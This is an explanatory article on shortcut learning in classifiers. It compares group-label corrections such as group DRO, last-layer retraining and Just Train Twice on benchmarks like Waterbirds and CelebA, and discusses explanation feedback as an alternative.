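# Correcting Shortcut Learning: Explanation Feedback Compared with Group Labels

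## How shortcuts hurt some groups, and what can be annotated to correct them

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model predicts a class from a feature that accompanies the class in the training data but is irrelevant to it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens, which differ between hospitals, instead of signs of the disease. Such a model can score well on scans from the hospitals it was trained on and fail on scans from elsewhere.

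The problem goes by many names. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), lists dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias among them. Other researchers call it the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that these communities pursue the same goal but mostly cite their own members. The misleading feature is a shortcut, which many papers call a spurious feature or a confounder. The feature that properly determines the class is the core feature.

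### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on corrections uses a small artificial dataset called Waterbirds, in which the shortcut is the background behind a bird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it from an existing collection of bird photographs in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, and waterfowl, such as mallards, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

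Every image comes with a class label, landbird or waterbird. A shortcut label records the background, and a group label combines the two, for example "waterbird on land". Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The table gives their sizes, taken from *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024). Its last column gives the accuracy of an imaginary classifier that recognises backgrounds perfectly and ignores the bird.

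| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Accuracy of the background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |

The imaginary classifier predicts "landbird" for every land scene and "waterbird" for every water scene. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. All of its 240 errors fall on landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, the two minority groups, and it gets every image in them wrong. (A real classifier would now and then mistake the background, and so would score slightly above zero there.)

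A second imaginary classifier ignores the background and identifies the bird correctly in 90% of the same images. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training data. By that sort of average, the background classifier beats the bird classifier, although only the bird classifier would be useful to someone who wanted to identify the bird.

### Three accuracies

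Three different averages are in use, and confusing them makes results look better or worse than they are. Write acc(g) for the share of images in group g that a classifier gets right, n(g) for the number of images in the group, n for the total and m for the number of groups. Then:

- overall accuracy = the sum over groups of (n(g) / n) × acc(g)
- worst-group accuracy = the smallest acc(g)
- average group accuracy = (1 / m) × the sum over groups of acc(g)

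On the training data, the background-only classifier has an overall accuracy of 95.0%, a worst-group accuracy of 0% and an average group accuracy of 50%. The classifier that is right about nine birds in ten, whatever the background, gets 90% on all three measures. A classifier that ignores the image and always predicts "landbird" has a lower overall accuracy than the background-only classifier, 76.8%, but the same worst-group and average group accuracy.

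Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of groups in the data. In the Waterbirds test set, half the birds of each class are on land and half are on water, so the same background-only classifier would drop from 95% to 50% accuracy there. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set and call the result average accuracy. This measure estimates overall accuracy on data like the training data. It is not comparable to the average group accuracy that Delzer and Bender use as their main measure, which is identical to the "mean group accuracy" in Lee and colleagues.

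The validation set, which researchers hold back from training and use to choose settings such as training length, also has an even split of backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of concept vectors, reports that this set has 1,199 images. If it had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single image would change that group's accuracy by seven percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

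### What trained networks do

Real networks fall between the two imaginary classifiers. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and trained it further on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images of every group. On test images, its average accuracy, weighted as above, was 97.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had fitted the 240 exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that worked on new exceptions. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data, so a loss of 40 points in that group lowers the weighted average by less than half a point.

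Uncorrected models in other papers score well above or below 60%. Lee and colleagues, who also began with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 but used a different optimiser and a shorter training run, measured 28.35% accuracy in the worst group and 72.08% on average across groups. Kirichenko and colleagues measured 73.8% in the worst group on their own rebuilt version of the data, which had the same 95% correlation. This 45-point gap between uncorrected models is larger than the gain from many corrections, so a correction has to be judged against the baseline in its own paper.

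There is good evidence that the background is to blame. *Attention IoU* (2025) trained models on versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 100% of the birds stood on the matching background. As that share rose, worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.21, and heatmaps of the regions behind the predictions moved from the bird to its surroundings. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested this more directly by blanking out parts of 1,000 test images before giving them to a trained Waterbirds model. With only the background left, the model scored 90.6% and 97.3% on two of the groups and 30.3% and 34.5% on the other two, much like the background-only classifier. With only the foreground left, accuracy fell by about nine points in the model's two strongest groups and rose by seven or eight in its two weakest. The masks came from the model's own processing, so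 some of the "backgrounds" may have contained bits of bird, but the direction of the effect is hard to explain unless the model relies on the background.

### What people can annotate

Correcting a shortcut requires someone to supply information beyond images and class labels. The reason, which *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) draws from earlier work, is that two different causal accounts can produce exactly the same training data but imply that different features will stay reliable elsewhere. For example, if every landbird in a dataset stood in a forest, the data could not show whether "landbird" referred to the bird or the trees.

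One way to help correct a shortcut is to label it in each image. If the images already have class labels, each needs only one more label, such as land or water for the background. Adding this label takes little effort when the shortcut is as plain as a background, provided that someone has first identified the background as the shortcut. Other shortcuts are harder to divide into categories. In one of their datasets, Delzer and Bender use a watermark whose opacity varies continuously, and they convert the opacity to a yes-or-no label by splitting the scale at one half.

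The alternative is explanation feedback. A person, or a substitute such as a second model trained on unbiased data, examines an explanation of what information the model relied on and judges whether that information was relevant. Three kinds of explanation matter here.

A saliency map, or heatmap, scores each pixel of an image by its contribution to the model's prediction. One common technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the model's output and distributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons feeding it in proportion to their contributions, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. If a model depends on the background, the bright areas of the map lie on the forest or the lake. But a map shows only locations. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers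 through Generating Counterexamples* that it can miss a model's sensitivity to size or colour and cannot highlight the absence of a feature.

A concept vector describes the model in general, not its treatment of one image. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. To find the vector for "water background", a researcher collects the activations of images with and without water and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's weights are the concept vector. The researcher then measures how fast the "waterbird" score rises as the activations move slightly in the direction of this vector (formally, the dot product of the score's gradient with the vector). A steep rise means that the model is sensitive to water. This method needs shortcut labels, and the images must be chosen carefully. In preliminary experiments for *SwordBench*, randomly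 chosen Waterbirds images gave vectors that followed the bird instead of the background, because the two so often occur together. The benchmark therefore compares landbirds on land with landbirds on water, and waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, so the vector depends on the same scarce images, the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land.

A counterfactual image is a copy of an image with the smallest meaningful edit that changes the model's prediction. An image generator usually produces the copy and keeps it realistic, because otherwise the smallest edit tends to be faint noise that means nothing to a human viewer. The difference between the original and the copy shows a feature the prediction depends on. Delzer and Bender give an example from a smile classifier trained on photographs with a watermark in the corner. For one face, the edit correctly turned the mouth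 into a smile. For another, it left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark more opaque, which was enough to change the prediction to "smiling".

### The dispute

Researchers disagree about which annotation is worth collecting. On one view, group labels are enough for a correction. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ordinary training usually teaches a network the core feature along with the shortcut, so refitting the last layer on a small set with equal groups is enough. Sagawa and colleagues use the labels to minimise the highest group loss, a method called group DRO. Lee and colleagues object that irrelevant image regions are often too varied to sort into categories, and they ask people only whether a saliency map falls on the right thing. Bender and colleagues add that group labels are often unavailable, that a few minority images represent their group poorly however much weight they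 receive, and that each additional shortcut splits the data into smaller groups. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) combines the two approaches by clustering a model's heatmaps, treating the clusters as shortcut labels, and passing the resulting groups to an existing group method. This approach assumes that explanations are useful because they make group labels easier to obtain. The case for explanation feedback as a correction in its own right is strongest if explanations also contain information that true group labels lack.

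## The case for group labels: robust training and last-layer retraining

Sagawa and colleagues minimise the highest group loss with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). A distributionally robust model does well under every data distribution in a chosen set, not just the training distribution. For group DRO, the set contains all mixtures of the groups. On Waterbirds, these include the training mix, in which 73% of images are landbirds on land, and a mix containing only waterbirds on land.

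The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its groups, so no mixture is harder than its hardest group taken alone. The search over endless mixtures therefore shrinks to a comparison of four numbers. Write θ for the network's parameters and L(g, θ) for its average loss on the training images in group g. The objectives are then:

- ordinary training: minimise over θ the sum over groups of (n(g) / n) × L(g, θ)
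- group DRO: minimise over θ the largest L(g, θ)

Waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of the weight in the ordinary training loss. Group DRO puts all the weight on them whenever their loss is the highest of any group. It needs a group label for every training image, but the finished network takes only the image as input.

### How group DRO moves its weights

The obvious procedure is to find the worst group at each step and train on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this type unstable in some settings. Their own gives each group a weight, q(g), and shifts the weights gradually:

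1. Start with weights that add up to 1, such as 0.25 for each of four groups.
2. Draw some training images and compute the network's loss on each group.
3. Multiply each q(g) by exp(η × loss on g), where η is a small step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the network with a gradient step in which each group counts in proportion to q(g), then return to step 2.

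Suppose η is 0.1, one group has a loss of 2 and the other three each have a loss of 0.2. One round raises the first group's weight from 0.25 to about 0.29, and ten rounds at the same losses would raise it to 0.67. In practice, the network improves on that group as the group's weight grows, and the weight stops rising once the group's loss falls to about the weighted average. The procedure adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues prove that it converges when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

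### Memorised exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds and two larger datasets, and with standard settings it made a large difference only on Waterbirds. CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Gender is the shortcut, because only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. MultiNLI contains 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies a contradiction. Group DRO and ordinary training both reached a worst-group accuracy of 99% or more on the training data. On the test data, both scored 41.1% on CelebA, and they were within a point of each other on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, group DRO scored 76.9% and ordinary training scored 60.0%.

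The reason is that a large network can fit every training example. Once its loss is close to zero on every example, it is also close to zero in every group, so there is almost nothing left to minimise in the largest group loss. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* with a toy classifier that has one shortcut feature, one core feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. Ordinary training fits the majority examples using the shortcut, then memorises each minority example by its noise values, which does not help the classifier on new minority examples.

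The remedy is regularisation strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. An ℓ2 penalty, for example, adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. The usual λ for this network is 0.0001, and Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The network then has to get some training images wrong, and the objective determines which. Ordinary training loses accuracy on the minority groups, and its worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, well below its score without the penalty. Group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. It did about as well with early stopping in place of the stronger penalty, reaching 86.0% and 88.3%. Early stopping also raised its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI to 77.7%, where stronger penalties had not helped.

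Even then, the model generalises less well on small groups. In the regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n(g), where C is a tuned constant, to each group's loss before comparing the groups. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land get an extra 0.27 and the 3,498 landbirds on land an extra 0.03. Because the addition is the same for every image in a group, its only effect is to make small groups count as the worst more often, so training continues on them after their raw loss has fallen below the others'. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and by about one point on CelebA. At C = 4, the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones.

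### Is balancing enough?

A much simpler way to use group labels is to give each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. Sagawa and colleagues did this by sampling images from every group equally often, and they tuned the regularisation separately for each method. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting small groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
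| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, fixed weights bring most of the benefit, but on MultiNLI they do worse than no correction. Sagawa and colleagues think the weights there emphasized the rare group too much at the expense of the rest, since equal weights do not produce equal losses when some groups are easier to fit than others. In theory, some set of fixed weights always leads to the group DRO solution if the loss is convex, but there may be no such set if it is non-convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct a two-example case in which group DRO reaches a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting ends up at 1.0.

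Idrissi and colleagues tested the simple methods more thoroughly, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset. They ran each combination five times and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They also added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the shortcut is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Reweighting draws from each class or group equally often. Downsampling discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest.

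| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Downsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

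On CelebA, downsampling keeps 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 photographs, about 3% of the training set, yet comes within 1.3 points of group DRO, a gap smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Downsampling also depends much less on regularisation. Restricting the search to weakly regularised models lowered its score by 1.5 points on average, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for reweighting groups. A reweighted network can still memorise its few minority images. Downsampling goes further by removing the majority images that made the shortcut useful.

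MultiNLI is again the exception, and group DRO beats the next-best method there by 8.4 points. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the shortcut helps with only a small part of the data and a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild shortcut, whereas group DRO can adjust its group weights according to the losses.

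Perhaps the most striking result in this trial is that ordinary training reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues. Ordinary training uses no group labels, but Idrissi and colleagues used them to choose among its 50 combinations of settings. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, ordinary training lost 15.6 points on average over the four datasets, and group DRO lost 14.9. Group labels in the validation set thus improved results about twice as much as group labels in the training set, which gave group DRO a lead of 7 points over ordinary training.

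Scores for group DRO also vary widely between papers. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 78.6% on Waterbirds, a figure taken from another team's benchmark, whereas Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4%. That gap is far larger than the one between group DRO and balancing on this dataset.

### Last-layer retraining

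If validation labels are so valuable, they could do more than select among finished models. Kirichenko and colleagues use them to refit one layer. In an image network, the layers before the last form a feature extractor. The final linear layer multiplies each number in the extractor's output by a weight and adds up the results to give a score for the class. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the extractor and replaces the final layer:

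1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Take held-out images with group labels, usually the validation set. Keep every image from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
3. Run these images through the frozen extractor and record their features.
4. Discard the old final layer and fit a logistic regression from the features to the class. Its objective is the average classification loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.
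5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten random balanced subsets and average the ten sets of weights.

Step 4 uses an L1 penalty, which drives many weights to exactly zero. Without it, the regression could fit the balanced images by chance, because there are few of them compared with the number of features. The penalty's strength, λ, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues tune it on one half of the validation set and then refit on the whole set. The images have to be new to the network, because refitting on images from the original training set gave clearly worse results.

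Last-layer retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. Published scores for group DRO were 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%. Delzer and Bender point out that group DRO needs group labels for all training and validation images, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the held-out set. Once the features of 1.2 million images are stored, retraining the last layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

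Refitting can succeed only if the features already describe the bird and not just the background. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing their Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network that scored 73.8% in the worst group on normal test images scored 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained without any minority images, scored 38.4% on normal images but 94% on grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Both networks could therefore recognise birds, but their final layers gave the background too much weight.

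Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the method to test whether group DRO, which changes the whole network, improves the features or only weights them better. If it improves the features, a group DRO network should still beat an ordinary one after both have had their last layers refitted on the same balanced data. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% and group DRO 90.6% before the refit, and 91.1% and 90% after it. None of the specialised training methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any of six datasets. Refitting also did not improve the best group DRO networks, as one would expect if their final layers were already close to optimal.

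This is strong evidence that group DRO works mainly through the final layer, but performance on Waterbirds overstates the support for the claim that ordinary training supplies the features. Izmailov and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet and reached 88.2% by fitting just its last layer on Waterbirds. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, reached 94% in this way and 94.3% when its extractor was also trained on Waterbirds. Most of the bird features in these networks therefore came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning. Training on the target data helped more on the other image datasets.

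### When the core feature is missing

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the limits of their claim, using small networks and artificial images. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed the object to classify. When the shortcut matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, refitting the last layer recovered the core feature almost perfectly. When it matched in every training image, refitting still worked for digits and clothing but not for cars and trucks, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1.

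*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a theoretical result consistent with this. It studies a two-layer network trained to detect whether two binary inputs differ. Neither input predicts the answer alone. A third input, the shortcut, gives the right answer in all but a small minority of examples. The network learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate, and its success on the majority then slows the learning of everything else. If the minority share shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough data to learn the task without a shortcut. The first layer would then contain little information about the core feature (whether the two inputs differ) for last-layer retraining to use. For a constant minority share, simulations suggest that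 the network eventually learns the core feature but also keeps the shortcut.

In deeper networks, a core feature can also appear in one layer and fade in later ones. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and on clean data, layer by layer. It finds that early layers contribute to shortcut learning mostly by encoding the shortcut, and late layers mostly by losing the core feature. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) refit the classifier on features selected from all layers rather than only the last, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

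The balanced data matter at least as much as the refit. Some researchers had found that refitting helps even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set, which would make group labels unnecessary. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by separately varying the ratio of minority to majority examples in the training and held-out sets from 0.05 to 1. Refitting clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They trace the earlier successes to hidden balancing. In one case, the held-out images came from the evenly split Waterbirds validation set. In another, the method gave extra weight to examples that the first network got wrong. Last-layer retraining is therefore best seen as a way to use knowledge of the groups with little compute, rather than as a substitute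 for that knowledge.

### Do retrained models still use the shortcut?

In the main objection to last-layer retraining, critics accept its scores but question what they prove. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the method on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a set of skin photographs where the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but no malignant case does. The researchers created the missing group by pasting patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images.

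The refit clearly helped the groups that had scored worst before it. Waterbirds on land rose from 72.86% to 92.55%, and malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.38% to 85.84%. But different groups scored worst afterward. On Waterbirds, the lowest score was 91.33%, for landbirds on water, and on ISIC it was 77.72%, for benign lesions without a patch.

| ISIC group | Before the refit | After the refit |
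|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.77% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.00% | 98.61% |

Le and colleagues found that retraining had set 65% of the final layer's weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on ISIC, so the models no longer used a large part of their features. To see what the models still relied on, they drew class activation maps for selected benign images with a patch. These heatmaps combine the features' responses at each place in the image according to their final-layer weights. In some images, the retrained model responded only to the lesion. In others, it responded more to the lesion than before but still partly to the patch.

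The responses of single neurons in the feature layer suggested why. Some neurons responded to patches or image edges and hardly at all to the lesion, and the refit had switched these off. Others responded to the lesion whether or not there was a patch, and the refit had kept them. A third kind responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when one was present, and the refit had kept some of these too. The refit can only turn a neuron up or down as a whole, so it can't keep the core feature and drop the shortcut when both share a neuron. How often this happens probably depends on the data. Plots of the features in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) show the shortcut fairly well separated on Waterbirds but entangled with other features on CelebA.

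The maps alone are weak evidence. Le and colleagues show only a handful of images, warn against generalising from ISIC, and concede that activation maps may be inaccurate. But the reported accuracies, which do not depend on the maps, raise the same doubt. After the refit, the model recognised 98.61% of malignant lesions with a pasted patch and 85.84% of those without. If the two sets of lesions are otherwise alike, the patch still affects the prediction. It may now even count as a sign of malignancy, since the pasted patches could look different from the photographed ones and the refit had 60 examples to learn from.

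Before the refit, the model scored about 65% on malignant lesions both with and without a patch. This also counts against the shortcut explanation, since a model that took patches as a sign of a benign lesion should have done worse on malignant lesions with a patch. Its low worst-group accuracy probably had more to do with the shortage of malignant images, 1,914 against 14,445 benign ones. If so, much of the gain from the refit would come from answering "malignant" more often, which would also explain why accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points.

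Worst-group accuracy is therefore better evidence about a model's errors than about the features it relies on. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) treats a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy as a strong sign of reliance on a shortcut. That is reasonable on Waterbirds, where other tests agree, but ISIC shows that such a gap can have another cause. A small gap is even weaker evidence that a model does not use a shortcut, because the model can use one and still do well in every group if the shortcut rarely changes its predictions on the test images. This hardly matters if the model will be used only on those groups, but it does matter if the patches elsewhere are larger or have another colour, since no group label covers that case. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves suggest that saliency maps or masks could guide which features the last layer uses.

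### Finer weights and better features

Recent work keeps the group labels and tries to get more out of them. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, point out that last-layer retraining fits its weights on the small labelled set alone. Their method, GSR, uses the labelled images as a target and trains on other images, which need no group labels. It first sets aside part of the training set, for example 10%, and trains the network on the rest. It then repeats a cycle:

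1. Refit the last layer on the images set aside, each with its own weight. All weights are equal at first.
2. Measure the loss of each group on half of the labelled validation images, and increase the importance of high-loss groups exponentially, much as group DRO does.
3. Estimate for each image set aside how a little more weight would change those group losses.
4. Raise the weights of images that would help and lower those of images that would harm, down to zero if necessary.

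The estimate in step 3 is an influence function. It multiplies the gradient of the target loss by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and by the gradient of the loss on the image in question. This would take far too much computation for a whole network, but for one regularised linear layer it is exact and practical. Removing the Hessian lowered the score on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.5%.

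That equals last-layer retraining on Waterbirds. On CelebA, GSR was slightly worse, at 87.0% against 88.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 78.5%, ahead of both last-layer retraining and group DRO, and its mean over four datasets was 82.5%, against 81.5% for last-layer retraining and 82.0% for group DRO. These margins are small, and GSR's tolerance of label errors may be more useful. When Qiao and colleagues mislabelled the class of up to 40% of the images set aside, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because almost all the mislabelled minority images received a weight near zero. The labels on the target images still had to be correct, so GSR needs careful annotation, but for a smaller set. It also lowers average accuracy and does not change the features.

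Park and colleagues target the features with a method called SCER, which averages each group's features during training. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land gives a direction for the background, and the difference between the averages for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a direction for the bird. SCER adds a penalty to a worst-group loss when the classifier's weights line up with the background direction, and a reward when they line up with the bird direction. It reached 91.4% on CelebA, about three points above last-layer retraining, and 91.2% on Waterbirds, slightly below last-layer retraining.

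True group labels also outperformed inferred ones in a recent comparison. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) infers the groups by slightly altering each training image and recording whether the trained model's prediction changes. On Waterbirds, using the inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while using true group labels raised it to 85.8%.

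## Upweighting hard examples when training groups are unlabelled

Because a network that relies on a shortcut errs mainly on the minority groups, its mistakes give a rough guide to which images belong to them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use this in a correction known as JTT, which needs no group labels on the training images:

1. Train a first network in the ordinary way, but only for T epochs (passes through the training data).
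2. Put every training image that it misclassifies into an error set, E.
3. Copy the images in E so that each appears λ times in the training data. All other images appear once.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged data and discard the first.

The new network therefore minimises

λ × (sum of the losses on images in E) + (sum of the losses on all other images)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary training. The best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100 on Waterbirds, and T = 1 and λ = 50 on the much larger CelebA. The length of the first run, T, matters because a network that has memorised its training data makes no errors on it, which leaves E empty. If the run is too short, E fills with images that are hard only for a half-trained network.

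The table compares worst-group accuracies. Its last column gives the share of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO that JTT closes.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

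On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary training. The drop ranged from 1.5 points on CivilComments to 7.6 on CelebA.

### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues checked E against the true group labels, which JTT had not seen in training. They measured recall, the share of the worst group's training examples that were in E, and precision, the share of E that belonged to the worst group.

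| Dataset | Worst group's share of training data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

The error set includes most of the worst group, but the majority of its examples come from other groups. On Waterbirds, the reported rates imply an error set of about 257 images. The next table breaks this set down by group and shows how λ = 100 changes each group's weight in training.

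| Group | Training images | Images in E | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73.0% | 12.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22.0% | 48.0% |

More than half of E consists of waterbirds on water, for which the background predicts the correct label. The briefly trained network probably misclassifies them because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, so it tends to predict "landbird". When Liu and colleagues removed these images from E, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they used true labels to upweight only the examples that contradict the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below JTT's. Much of JTT's benefit thus comes from correcting the class imbalance, which is a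 separate problem from the shortcut.

### Group membership or hardness?

Upweighting the images in E could help because they are hard or because they come from the right groups. Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86%. The benefit on Waterbirds therefore seems to come mostly from group membership. The test is weaker for waterbirds on land, because E already held 49 of the 56 images in that group and random replacement could change little. But the swap did replace most of the other images in E, and their difficulty evidently mattered little.

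A coarser swap required each replacement to match the original only in whether the background suited the bird. Replacing the images whose background did suit the bird lowered worst-group accuracy considerably, and by more than the earlier swap. Nearly all of those images in E are waterbirds on water, whereas random replacements from the training set would be mostly landbirds on land. The swap therefore changed the mix of groups, which fits the same explanation.

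A fixed list of probable minority images works better than a list of hard images that is updated during training. An older method, which minimises the average loss on whichever fraction of the training data is currently hardest (the conditional value at risk), reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. Its selection kept changing as the network learned, and at some points on Waterbirds it covered as little as 20% of the worst group. JTT showed the same weakness when Liu and colleagues recomputed E during the second training run. Updating E every 10 epochs gave 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 epochs.

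### Labels for tuning and a stronger baseline

JTT still depends on group labels, because Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below ordinary training in the main comparison. But JTT needs few labels. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, and accuracy dropped to 76.0% only when they halved that number.

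Idrissi and colleagues raise a more serious objection in their trial of simple balancing, which also tested JTT. On CelebA, JTT scored 75.6%, below the 79.7% of ordinary training. The difference is within the spread between repeated runs, but the trial did not reproduce the 34-point advantage reported in the original JTT paper. Over four datasets, JTT averaged 74.1%, only 0.6 points above ordinary training, which closed less than a tenth of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

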